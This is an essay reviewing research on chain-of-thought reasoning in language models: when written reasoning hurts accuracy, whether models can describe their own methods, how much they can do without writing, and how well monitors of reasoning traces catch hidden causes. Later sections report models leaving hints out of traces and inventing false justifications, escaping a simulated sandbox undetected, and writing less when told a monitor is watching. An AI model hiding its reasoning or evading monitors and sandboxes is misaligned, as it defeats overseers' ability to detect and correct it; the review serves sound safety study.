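People who try to explain why things belong to a category tend to look for a general rule, which slows them down when the category has exceptions. To test whether models have the same problem, Liu and colleagues made lists of ten vehicles, each labeled class A or B. Vehicles for cold places were mostly in one class and vehicles for warm places in the other, but about a fifth of the vehicles broke this rule. Each vehicle also had a unique number plate, so a model could instead remember which plate went with which class.

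The model guessed the class of each of ten vehicles and learned after each guess whether it was right. It repeated the list until it got all ten right in one pass or reached the limit of 15 passes. GPT-4o needed 2.9 passes on average when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned first. With reasoning, the average rose from 2.3 to 6.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 2.4 to 5.5 for Claude 3 Opus.

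With reasoning, GPT-4o kept classifying about eight vehicles out of ten correctly, the same share the climate rule gets right, even though the earlier vehicles and their correct classes were still in the conversation. Reasoning did help on the first pass, when the model hadn't seen any of the plates before.

### Tasks where writing did no consistent harm

On the other three tasks, the human result mostly didn't carry over.

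In the logic task, the model judged whether two statements could both be true, such as "if A then it is always the case that B" and "A, but it is not the case that B". People get worse at spotting the contradiction after they try to explain how both statements could hold. GPT-4o's accuracy was close to chance when it answered directly, and reasoning raised it to about 94% on two of the three sets of statements. Llama 3.1 70B also improved a lot. But Claude 3 Opus did somewhat worse with reasoning on all three sets, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse on two. Liu and colleagues suggest that models have seen much formal logic in training, whereas the people in the original experiment had no expertise in it.

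Another task described two glasses of water and asked how full one must be for its water to reach the rim at the same tilt as the other's. People do better at this if they imagine tilting the glasses than if they reason in words. Models scored 35% to 42% when they answered directly and 31% to 40% when they reasoned first, where guessing would give 25%. Liu and colleagues think models have no experience of movement to draw on, so writing has nothing to interfere with. But the test had only 100 problems, and the models did badly either way, so it could have missed a moderate drop in accuracy.

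The last task was to choose the best of four flats from a long list of their good and bad features. In the original experiment, people chose worse after deliberating than after doing something unrelated, a finding that Newell and Shanks doubt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose better with reasoning, by 10 to 14 points, presumably because it could go back to the list and add up the features, which people couldn't do from memory. Llama 3.1 70B did far worse with reasoning, mainly because it often gave no answer.

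Liu and colleagues give a sensible reason for each mismatch, but they came up with some of them after choosing tasks that might not suit models. They also accept that adapting the tasks may have removed the original effect. A model that had to work from a partial memory of the flats might have deliberated as badly as people do.

### Is the human literature a good guide?

Three out of six could be a lucky choice of tasks, so Liu and colleagues tested whether choosing tasks from research on humans had given them unusually bad cases. Their six tasks gave 50 comparisons between direct answers and written reasoning, counting each model on each set of problems separately. They took another 378 such comparisons from *To CoT or not to CoT?*, a large survey by Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024). They drew 50 of these at random, calculated the average loss of accuracy, and repeated this 100,000 times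 (bootstrapping). None of the random samples had a larger average loss than the six tasks, and only 11 had at least as many comparisons in which accuracy fell.

Written reasoning lowered the score in 30 of the 50 comparisons, but large gains on the logic task almost cancelled the losses. Excluding the vehicle task, the published figures give an average loss of only about 0.3 percentage points. The random samples showed better results because writing usually helps on the benchmarks in the survey, which include a lot of mathematics. The test therefore shows that writing helps much less on these six tasks than on typical benchmarks, which is a weaker claim than that it usually does harm.

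The test also treats the 50 comparisons as independent, although they come from six tasks and a handful of models. If a task suits direct answers, it will produce a group of losses. The human literature may well be a useful guide to where written reasoning lowers performance, but showing how useful would require many more tasks.

### A damaged perception or a bad method

The study's most quoted figure, a drop of 36 points on the letter strings, compares two different models. OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons, got 57.7% of 440 problems right, while GPT-4o got 94% right without reasoning. The two models differ in other ways too, but most of the gap remains when GPT-4o is compared with itself. It got only 62.5% right when it reasoned about what seem to be the same 440 problems.

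It is hard to tell whether a drop like this means that writing spoils the model's use of what it has seen or just leads it to choose a worse method. For the vehicles, the method seems to have been at fault. Without guidance on method, GPT-4o tried to make the climate rule work. When Liu and colleagues told it to focus on the number plate and first check whether an earlier vehicle had the same one, it got every vehicle right on the second pass in all 15 trials, with or without reasoning.

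Performance on the letter strings was harder to improve. Telling GPT-4o to look for familiar letter pairs, which is roughly what people seem to do, raised its accuracy with reasoning from 64% to only 68%. Having it write five lines of thought and vote for the best one didn't help much either. The model may be unable to check letter pairs reliably in writing, or its direct answers may draw on patterns that a short instruction doesn't capture.

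There is now better evidence of what goes wrong when models reason about pictures. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) tested models on simple spatial questions, such as which of two overlapping shapes is in front. Short written reasoning lowered accuracy in six of the eight main open models, by 1.4 to 9.2 points, and raised it in one. Part of this effect came from an artificial set of scenes in which the front shape was almost always the larger one. Without those scenes, written reasoning lowered accuracy in three models and raised it in one.

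The models did worse because of what they wrote in their reasoning. When Zhang replaced the first claim in the reasoning with a true one, five of the six models tested scored 14 to 35 points higher than they had without any reasoning. Meaningless filler of the same length made little difference, so the length of the text wasn't the problem. Showing the picture again after the reasoning recovered less than a point, so the models hadn't lost track of the picture either.

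Zhang also mirrored photographs in which one thing was to the left of another, so that the right answer changed. When seven models answered directly, they gave the original answer about 70 percentage points less often for the mirrored photographs. When they first reasoned about the original photograph and Zhang then swapped in the mirrored one, they gave the original answer only about 3 points less often, because they were relying on their written reasoning and hardly using the picture.

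At least the three models that Zhang examined internally still had the correct information. A simple classifier could usually identify from their activations which shape was in front, even while they were writing a false answer. Witnesses who describe a robber also seem to keep their visual memory of him, so this result matches verbal overshadowing more closely than a lower score alone would.

### Newer models

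Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated all six of their tasks on 2026 models. Zhang's results suggest that visible reasoning hurts performance on image tasks less in the best of these newer models. It didn't significantly hurt any of six frontier models on a hard set of overlapping shapes, and GPT-6 Astra did slightly better with it.

Most of these models did some hidden reasoning even when Zhang asked for just the answer, so Zhang was often comparing two kinds of reasoning. Astra's result is easier to interpret because at its lowest setting it used hidden reasoning on only 29% of the questions, and writing out its reasoning still helped. However, Qwen3.8-Max did worse when Zhang switched its hidden reasoning on.

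Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon also detected the change when Zhang swapped the picture after they had written about it, and they answered from the new picture. Three other frontier models answered from their earlier text, much as the open models did. But Zhang had switched off reasoning for those three at the final step, so they may have relied on the text only because they couldn't re-examine the picture.

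*Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) reports that gradually blurring medical images lowered the accuracy of two small open models much more sharply when they wrote out their reasoning than when they answered directly. However, the direct answers also held up fairly well when the image was completely black, so the models must have been getting some of them from the wording of the question. A doctor might prefer a model whose accuracy falls when the image is unreadable.

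*Implicit In-Context Learning* (Ma and Xu, 2025) is the closest follow-up on letter strings. GPT-4o learned two artificial grammars somewhat better than o3-mini, a reasoning model, but this again compares different models. In another experiment, o3-mini rejected nearly every sentence of a made-up language, often explaining that a correct sentence had to match one of the examples exactly. GPT-4o accepted about 60% of the correct sentences. o3-mini seems to have settled on a rule that was too strict, as GPT-4o did when it wrote that every string had seven letters.

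Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, avoided the problem of comparing different models by switching the thinking mode of the same model on and off. They tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters on tasks such as counting letters and recognising palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions. These are Qwen3.6-27B's scores on the palindromes:

| Examples shown first | Thinking off | Thinking on |
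|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| One | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| Four | 95.2% | 88.6% |

The same model could gain or lose from thinking on the same task, depending on how many examples it had seen. After four examples, it recognised 91% of the real palindromes without thinking but only 77% with thinking, and it almost never accepted a false one in either mode. This looks a little like the witnesses who became more cautious after describing a thief. Gemma4-31B performed almost the same in both modes on palindromes and most of the other tasks.

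Checking a palindrome is simple and easy to put into words, so verbal overshadowing gives no reason to expect a loss here. Unlike people, though, the models read text as tokens, and a single token often covers several letters. Larni and colleagues found that this explains many letter-counting mistakes, and it might make any written work with letters less reliable, including the string task.

Thinking can also change how a model understands a question. Most people take "some students passed" to mean that not all of them did, although the sentence is literally true even if they all passed. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, varied how much the same model thought before it interpreted such sentences. In 30 of 40 open models, more thinking led to a more literal reading of "some", "or" or both. GPT-5 also became more literal, while DeepSeek-V4 read "some" less literally.

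Whether this counts as a loss depends on the user, since a lawyer may want the literal reading. Several models also got better at understanding figurative language when they thought for longer. Qwen3-8B chose the everyday reading of "some" more often with 128 tokens of thinking than with none, but less often with 1,024. An experiment that tested only one trace length could have shown either effect.

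### Where writing helps

These losses are exceptions to a well-established pattern. Sprague and colleagues compared direct answers with written reasoning across 20 datasets and 14 models, and found that written reasoning produced large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, it made almost no difference unless the question or answer contained an equals sign. Much of the benefit came from carrying out steps in the right order, and an ordinary program designed for that task did it even better.

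Later results are mostly similar, though they cover more kinds of task. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) cites a benchmark by Aggarwal and colleagues in which more reasoning generally helped with algorithms, geometry and strategic games, but did little for simple factual questions and sometimes made the answers worse. The benchmark includes 72 subject areas where reasoning helps little or not at all.

This fits the argument about serial depth, but harder tasks don't always benefit from written reasoning. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that extra reasoning effort made no significant difference on two simpler tests of understanding what other people think, but lowered performance on more complex ones.

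### The cost of requiring a trace

A developer who wants a trace for every answer therefore has to accept lower accuracy on some tasks and extra time and expense on nearly all. Accuracy fell by 23 points for GPT-4o on the letter strings, but any drop was too small to detect for the frontier models in Zhang's test. For the best current models, expense is probably a stronger reason than accuracy to do without a trace.

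Researchers already recommend leaving out written reasoning where it doesn't help. Sprague and colleagues suggested using it selectively, and *Post-Reasoning* suggests sending each question to a thinking or a non-thinking model as appropriate. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) argues for a dependable no-thinking mode in AI agents, partly because many of an agent's calls to the model are routine bookkeeping.

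For someone watching for misconduct, it matters little if a model stops writing out its reasoning about which of two shapes is in front, but it is more worrying if the model stops doing so for routine bookkeeping. In Korbak and colleagues' example of the planted instruction to transfer money, a monitor would have had no warning if the developer had classed transfers as routine and switched reasoning off for them.

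A trace can also be useful to a reader even when it makes the answer worse. Anyone who counts the letters can see why GPT-4o rejected DGBDQC. The answer depended on the false sentence in the trace, so that sentence both caused the mistake and explains it. If the developer has the model answer without a trace, the model will make fewer mistakes of this kind, but nobody will be able to read how it made the remaining ones.

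Switching reasoning on only for inspections wouldn't solve this problem. GPT-4o approached the vehicle task differently when it reasoned, so an inspector would learn only how it works when inspected. The developer could instead let the model answer first and explain afterwards. The explanation then can't make the answer worse, but the reader gets only a retrospective report.

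## What models can do without words, and whether they can describe it

An explanation that comes after the answer is of little use unless the model can describe how it reached that answer. Skilled people often can't describe how they do something, sometimes because they never had words for the steps, like typists who learned the keyboard by trial and error. In 2026, researchers put two small language models in much the same position by training Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b on four tasks until they could answer without writing any reasoning. The researchers then asked the models to explain their answers and state the rules.

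### A missing subtraction

One task used two small tables, which the researchers filled in afresh for every question. For example:

| Symbol | α | β | γ | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 7 | 2 | 9 | 4 |

| Number | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | green | blue | red | yellow |

If the question is "β and γ", the answer is yellow, because β is 2, γ is 9, the difference is 7, and 7 is yellow. The instructions never mentioned subtraction, so the models had to learn it from training examples. They couldn't memorise the answers, because the tables kept changing. A model that reliably gets these questions right must work out the difference somehow, so the researchers knew that a complete explanation had to include that step.

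Both models got better at all four tasks but generally couldn't explain what they had learned. The researchers also tried a variant in which the model had to add the two numbers. The trained model often stated this rule correctly, but it had done so about as often before training because adding is a good guess, so its correct answers don't show that it could describe what it had learned. Nisbett and Wilson compared people's explanations with observers' guesses to check for the same problem.

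The easiest task was to put numbers between 1 and 100 in increasing order. The models could explain this one, though not reliably, and they could see the sorted list when they justified it. One explanation, which the researchers treated as a mistake, was that the list was sorted by length and then alphabetically. For whole numbers this gives the same order (9 comes before 10 because it is shorter, and 47 before 52 because 4 comes before 5), so the model's answers couldn't show which rule it was following.

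The other two tasks were chess puzzles and a game the researchers invented. In the game, each player moves one piece around a 4 × 4 board, one square at a time, and can capture only when moving from a "hot" square. The hot squares form a checkerboard pattern. The models got better at choosing moves but made up rules to explain them, such as that the square between the two pieces had to be hot.

The researchers then let the models reason in writing before each move in this game. Both models learned to play, but neither wrote down the correct rules, and gpt-oss-20b kept writing that it didn't know them. A monitor reading these traces would have found out little about what the models had learned. But the models could also learn this game without writing, and one would expect traces to be least complete on tasks of that kind.

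### Would a better question have helped?

The models' explanations may have left out some of what they had learned. They had learned the tasks very narrowly and did notably worse when a task changed slightly, such as when they had to insert a number into a list that was already sorted. Knowledge that a model can use only in one format may be unavailable when someone asks about it in another. The long training on chess also damaged the models' ability to produce coherent text about chess, so their bad explanations don't show that they lacked access to their reasons. In Shanks and St. John's terms, the questions may have failed the sensitivity requirement.

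One reader of the study suspected that reasoning models would do better, although gpt-oss-20b is a small reasoning model. Another suggested that training can teach a rule either as a trait of the character the model plays or as a habit unconnected to any character. A model trained to choose risky bets can describe itself as a risk-taker because it has read about such people. There is no familiar type of person who converts symbols into numbers and subtracts them. Nobody in the discussion had tested this idea, but it would predict which habits a model can report.

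A third reader wanted to train a model on a task and then have it write instructions for an untrained copy of itself. This is close to the teach-aloud method that Stanley and colleagues used with people. The instructions would have to be the same for every question, because otherwise the trained model could write "the answer is yellow" and the copy would score perfectly without learning any rule.

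### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the one was wrong in a different way. Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced the network and found that one path estimated the size of the answer while another worked out only its last digit (6 plus 9 always ends in 5).

The small models made up rules for a game that nobody had described to them, whereas Haiku correctly described how people add. A typist who can't label a keyboard leaves blanks that show where knowledge is missing. Haiku gave a method that works in place of the missing knowledge, so someone who checked its explanation against a textbook would have found nothing wrong with it.

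### Models that report their preferences

Models do better when asked how much each of several known factors affects their choices. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary buyers, such as "Macbeth", who was shopping for a flat, and "Thor", who was shopping for a refrigerator. Each buyer had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of five features.

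Suppose Macbeth gives high ceilings a weight of 80 and quiet surroundings a weight of −40, and the two flats on offer are otherwise equal. Flat A scores 0.9 for ceilings and 0.8 for quiet, so its total is 72 − 32 = 40. Flat B scores 0.5 and 0.1, so its total is 40 − 4 = 36, and Macbeth takes flat A. The models were given 50 such choices for each buyer but never the weights. Plunkett and colleagues had the models make new choices and used those to estimate how much each feature counted. In separate conversations, they asked the models to state the weights.

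The stated weights correlated with the real ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect match. For the same models without the training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. Those models could only guess from what people usually like in a flat, which didn't help because the weights were random. The adding task at first lacked this comparison with models that hadn't had the training. The trained models' reports were still rough, since a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the weights.

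Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the buyers and tested them on the other half, where the correlations rose to about 0.75. The training also improved the models' reports about preferences they already had, which makes it less likely that they had only learned a trick for this test.

It is less clear where the reports came from. Since the models were answering for Macbeth, they may have learned facts about Macbeth's taste, much as someone could describe a friend's taste after watching the friend shop. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (*Can LLMs Introspect?*, 2026) point out that stored knowledge could explain the result without the model observing its decisions as it makes them. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. An accurate report is useful either way to a user who wants to know what a model cares about, but stored knowledge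 of how the model usually chooses may not be enough for a monitor checking what happened in one particular decision.

The contrast with the table task may be partly due to how the questions were asked. Plunkett and colleagues named the five features and asked for a number for each, while the models in the other study had to come up with the subtraction themselves. Model size may also matter, since GPT-4o is much larger than Llama 3.1 8B. A next experiment could list several possible rules for the table task, including the right one, and test whether the trained models recognise it, as Heimer Carlson recognised the sketch of the chicks.

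### Detecting a planted concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the activation pattern for a known concept while a model was processing something else, then asked whether the model detected anything. Models sometimes reported that something was there and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, generally did best, but the trend across models was not simple. Lindsey knew the right answer, as Johansson and Hall did when they swapped the photographs, so a made-up report would have been easy to spot.

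Singh and colleagues accept that a model can't detect the planted concept by reading its input, but they doubt that it is observing its own state. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone has altered my activations" and "something unusual is going on" were true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third kind of trial, in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often said that someone had altered their activations on these trials too, even after an explanation of the difference. Claude might have distinguished altered activations from the effect of a prompt, but Singh and colleagues couldn't test this because outsiders can't alter Claude's activations.

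They also describe a simple program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number gets too large. Its report would be accurate and would depend on the right internal cause, but few people would say the program was monitoring itself. To rule out such a simple mechanism in a model, researchers have to look at how the network produces the report. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tries to do this. Its experiments changed hidden activations while leaving the visible text the same, so the model couldn't have inferred the change by reading. The study found that the network processes information about the change and regulates whether to express it before it answers, which is more than the simple program does.

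Other tests of self-knowledge give conflicting results. In an experiment by Binder and colleagues, models trained to predict their own answers did so better than other models could, but a model could do this by working out the answer and then describing it. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) found that leading models had some access to how they would behave, but this ability did not carry over easily from one model or task to another. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed and cites a study by Song and colleagues, in which a model's judgments of whether sentences were grammatical matched its own probabilities no better than those of other models.

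Singh and colleagues also found that some apparent successes were much easier to achieve than they looked. In one earlier experiment, models learned to predict target labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations. A simple classifier given only the input did just as well. When Singh and colleagues scrambled the labels used to create the targets, so that the targets no longer followed the meaning of the text, Llama's accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the most common answer.

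Even the successful experiments concern reports of single parts of a computation, such as the weight of a feature or the presence of a concept. To explain the table task, a model would have to report two lookups, a subtraction and another lookup, in the right order. Someone reading a trace for signs of a plan needs this kind of step-by-step report, and there is much less evidence that models can give one.

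### How much a model can do without writing

The evidence that models can do more and more without writing is much clearer, because researchers can mark the answers. They estimate a model's no-CoT time horizon, which is the length of task it solves half the time without writing. To do this, they check that the model produced no hidden reasoning, correct for lucky guesses and weight each set of problems equally.

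*Think Fast* (2026) estimated a horizon of 3 minutes for GPT-5.5, with a margin of error from under a minute to about an hour. Its median forecast was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 by the end of the decade. In September 2026, the same researchers tested GPT-6 Astra and published their results in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*. These are some of the scores, all without written reasoning:

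| Problems | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Abstract pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (an arithmetic puzzle) | 3% | 15% |

The lookups resemble the boxes that each contain the number of another box. Astra followed chains of up to ten without a mistake. It may have found a shortcut, but earlier models evidently hadn't found one that worked as well.

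Turning these scores into a single time is much harder. The collection has so few long tasks that the first estimate, two and a half hours, had practically no upper limit. The researchers added ten imaginary sets of problems that would take a person between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would get all of them wrong. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. They think the true figure is probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

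A reader objected that nothing in the data supports the assumption of total failure. The researchers replied that Astra already fails at much shorter puzzles, so success on problems lasting days would be surprising. That is reasonable for the longest problems but less so for the two-hour ones. With the imaginary problems included, the fitted chance of success on a problem that takes a person t minutes is

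1 / (1 + (t/18.7)^0.554)

which is 80% at a minute and a half and still 26% at two hours, where the researchers had assumed zero. A curve this shallow means that Astra often fails at short problems and could sometimes solve very long ones, so "19 minutes" says little about any particular problem. The horizons for separate kinds of problem ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for a task in which Astra had to monitor another agent's actions.

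Even so, 8 minutes, the bottom of the range, is more than the researchers had expected by 2028. The British AI Security Institute found a similar jump on mathematics problems alone, measured by how long strong competition students would need to solve them. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese technology news article, the Institute's December report puts Astra at about 40 minutes and earlier models at no more than about 6. Mathematics is one of the subjects in which Astra improved most, so this figure may not apply to sudoku, let alone to planning a theft.

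The horizon measures how long a person would take, not how long a train of thought the model can have. A horizon of several minutes therefore doesn't show that the model has several minutes of unwritten thought in which to consider escaping, as some readers worried. Following ten lookups is slow for a person mainly because people work through them one at a time, while a network may combine several at once. Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by 12 percentage points when the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the question. These numbers contain no reasoning, so they presumably helped in the same way as Pfau and colleagues' rows of dots.

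### What the Institute found besides mathematics

Taylor and colleagues write that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. According to 凤凰网科技, recent models are better at leaving specified content out of a trace when told to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The Institute tested only explicit instructions and gives no figure for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

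In another test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their traces. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused to try, so it measures ability more than inclination. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

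Some models also behave differently when they suspect that someone is reading, which is a very simple form of reactivity. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in one trace that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less when told about a monitor. This makes the ability to work without written reasoning more important, because a model that has it can write less with a smaller loss in performance.

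### Why the ability is growing

In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI studied which parts of a model's development affect its no-CoT ability and its controllability. No-CoT ability rose as the base model's perplexity fell. A base model has been trained only to predict text, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts. If a model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that came next, its perplexity on them would be 4, the same as if it had given each one a probability of 1/4. Developers lower perplexity whenever they improve the base model.

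draganover collected further evidence of the same relationship and wants every leading developer to publish its figures. The relationship is a correlation, and perplexity also falls when developers make a model larger or train it on more text, so it doesn't show which change adds the extra unwritten steps. For a monitor this may not matter much, since all of these changes are things developers do anyway to make models better.

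Changes to a network's design can also help models do more without words. Looping is the obvious candidate for Astra, though its use there has only been reported. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt's impression that Astra can do hard competition problems "entirely in its head". It adds that OpenAI has not confirmed reports that the company deliberately limited how much of the model's work is visible. *astra is hard to monitor* recounts that Astra did worse than its predecessors on OpenAI's own monitorability tests. The cause is still unclear.

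Controllability seems to have other causes. In March 2026, OpenAI found low controllability in all the leading reasoning models it tested. The November study found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both raise it. Changes early in training could therefore make a model need its trace less, while later changes make the same model better at shaping its trace. Pachocki and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces as developers scale them up.

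### Is this automatisation?

In some ways these models resemble people who have practised a skill. They quickly solve problems that earlier models could solve only in writing, and readers can no longer see the steps in between. When asked about those steps, the models often give incomplete or false answers. Taatgen and Lee's air traffic controllers similarly stopped retrieving "Hold Level 1" from memory with practice, so they had less to report.

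But automatisation is a change in one person, who begins with instructions and gradually stops needing them. Astra is a different network from GPT-5.5, perhaps a deeper one, and nobody has shown that it ever needed to write the steps it now leaves out. A longer time horizon in a newer model is more like greater capacity than a skill gained through practice, because extra layers let a network do more steps in a row even if it has practised no more than its predecessor.

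The kinds of problem on which Astra improved also fit the theory badly. Taatgen and Lee expect people to merge steps only in situations that come up often. That kind of practice can't easily explain how a model follows ten lookups through a table it has never seen. The model may have practised lookups in general, but it can't have memorised that particular sequence. Astra's better scores on such problems seem to come more from a larger mental workspace than from a well-rehearsed routine.

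Something closer to automatisation could still happen during training. Predicting text is a kind of practice, and much of that text skips steps the writer found obvious. Training that rewards short traces could also teach a model to do in its activations what it used to write down. The models that learned the table task aren't examples of this, because they had never written out the subtraction. They are more like Logan's self-taught typists than like drivers who once recited the order of clutch and gear lever.

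To find out, researchers could teach a model the table task with the subtraction written out, then reward it for writing less until the subtraction disappeared from its trace. They could check that it was still subtracting by looking for the difference between the two numbers in its activations, and ask it at intervals to explain the rule. If the model could state the rule early in training but not later, it would have lost the ability to explain it, much as people are thought to. If it could still state the rule at the end, developers might be able to keep models able to explain their methods by teaching the written method first, though they would have to keep checking that the model still used the method it described.

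## What monitors of reasoning traces catch and miss

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning includes what drove its answer by planting a cause and looking for it in the trace. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues changed models' answers by adding cues to the prompts, and found that the models' explanations left the cues out. Those models reasoned in writing only because the prompt told them to. In 2025, Anthropic ran a similar test on two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1.

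### Slipping the model a note

Anthropic's researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were fairly innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. Others suggested something improper. In one, the researchers told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to a system, gave it the answer, and left it to decide whether to use it. When a model used a hint, the researchers checked whether its trace mentioned the hint.

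On average, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the group of hints that included the unauthorised access, Claude's rate was 41% and R1's was 19%. Traces that omitted a hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving hints out to keep their traces short.

The researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing the wrong answer whenever a hint pointed to it. The models learned to do this over 99% of the time, but in most settings less than 2% of their traces mentioned using the hint. In Anthropic's example, a medical question asks which of four things increases cancer risk, and the hint points to fish. The model writes a long argument for fish without mentioning the hint.

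The logic is the same as in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment, where no shopper gave position as a reason, but the evidence from models is better. Researchers can give a model the same question with and without the hint, whereas each shopper chose only once. Shoppers also gave their reasons after choosing, while a model writes its trace before answering, so forgetting can't explain why the trace leaves out the hint.

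But leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of a trace false. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that tests like Anthropic's confuse an incomplete trace with an unfaithful one. They found that many traces that failed a hint test, including more than half of those from some models, passed other measures of faithfulness. Their objection to the overall percentages is fair, but it doesn't apply to the argument for fish, where the model gave a made-up reason in place of the real one.

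### Hints that the model has to work out

Anthropic pointed out that its questions were too easy to require the models to reason in their traces. A model can use a hint like "the answer is A" without writing anything, so tests with such hints don't show whether it could leave out reasoning that it can only do in writing.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tested this, first measuring how well models could work out each clue without a trace. The three kinds of clue copied from Anthropic were trivial for every model, meaning the model was at least 99% sure of the answer straight away. METR then wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one, the answer was four more than the solution to a puzzle about a donkey eating pasta.

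METR attached the clues to math problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers, which are much harder to guess than A, B, C or D, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue. Among 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without writing out steps, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

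METR's standard is more lenient than Anthropic's. Suppose the clue is 7 + 8 × 2. If the model writes that it saw these numbers in a dream, then multiplies 8 by 2 and adds 7, its trace passes METR's test because it shows the steps. It would fail Anthropic's because it gives a false source for the numbers. Models were still unreliable by Anthropic's standard, even on complex clues. But a monitor would probably find a calculation suspicious enough to flag if the trace said the numbers came from a dream.

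METR also gave the problem, the trace and the answer to another model, OpenAI's o3, and had it judge whether there had been a clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used one and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. It did almost as well on trivial clues, even though models often didn't mention them.

Those figures would be less impressive if misconduct were rare. If 10 runs in 10,000 used a clue, the detector would catch nearly all of them, but it would also flag about 380 runs that hadn't used one. The comparison also made detection easier than it might be elsewhere, because the model couldn't solve the problems in the runs with clues but could sometimes solve those in the runs without. The detector may partly have been distinguishing traces that contained a real solution from those that didn't.

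### Does this hold for other models?

Scott Emmons and colleagues (2025) reported a similar pattern in Google's Gemini models, which often followed a simple hint without mentioning it. The models seldom followed a hint that required a calculation, and when they did, the calculation often appeared in the trace.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the experiment on eleven models from six families. They chose science questions that each model could usually answer correctly, so that following a wrong hint meant giving up an answer the model could have worked out. All eleven models followed simple hints to some extent. GPT-5.5 was the worst at mentioning them. It chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose that answer without a hint. With hints that required calculation,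 the difference fell to 5 points. Claude Opus 4.8 kept following these hints but almost always said so.

The experiment can't show why most models stopped following the complex hints. The models may have been unable to work out the hints, or less willing to use a hint once they had to reason about it explicitly. Only the first explanation supports the claim that difficult misconduct has to appear in the trace.

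Dhoot and colleagues also found that one model may have to write out a calculation that another can do without writing. Most of the models needed a trace for hints that involved multiplying large numbers, but a trace raised Opus 4.8's accuracy by at most 12 percentage points. A developer therefore can't test one model and assume that the next will have to write down the same things, especially now that models can do increasingly long tasks without a chain of thought.

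More encouragingly, models often wrote out the working for a complex hint even when they didn't need to. Every model followed each type of complex hint without mentioning it at most 30% of the time. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training has made this a habit. If so, different training could remove it.

### Three kinds of test

Hints test only one way in which a trace can be informative. In December 2025, OpenAI published *Monitoring Monitorability*, which introduced a set of 13 evaluations. OpenAI divides them into three kinds:

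| Kind of test | What the researchers do | What the monitor has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change something, such as adding a hint | Whether the change affected the answer |
| Process | Use a problem with only a few possible solutions | Which steps the model took |
| Outcome-property | Use a task where they can check a feature of the result, such as cheating | Whether the result has that feature |

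The process tests resemble Ericsson and Simon's advice to list the possible ways of doing a sum before reading what someone said about it. The outcome tests don't require the trace to explain anything. If a model writes "I'll make the test pass without fixing the bug" and then does it, the monitor can detect the cheating without knowing why the model cheated.

OpenAI scores monitors with g-mean², which multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it does not flag. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and wrongly flags 20% of honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

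In intervention tests, researchers also have to estimate how many runs the monitor should catch, because they can't tell which answers the hint changed. Suppose a model chooses answer B in 6 of 30 runs without a hint and in 18 of 30 with one. The hint probably accounts for about 12 of the 18, and the model would have chosen B in the other 6 anyway, like the students who would have named Tide without having memorised "ocean–moon".

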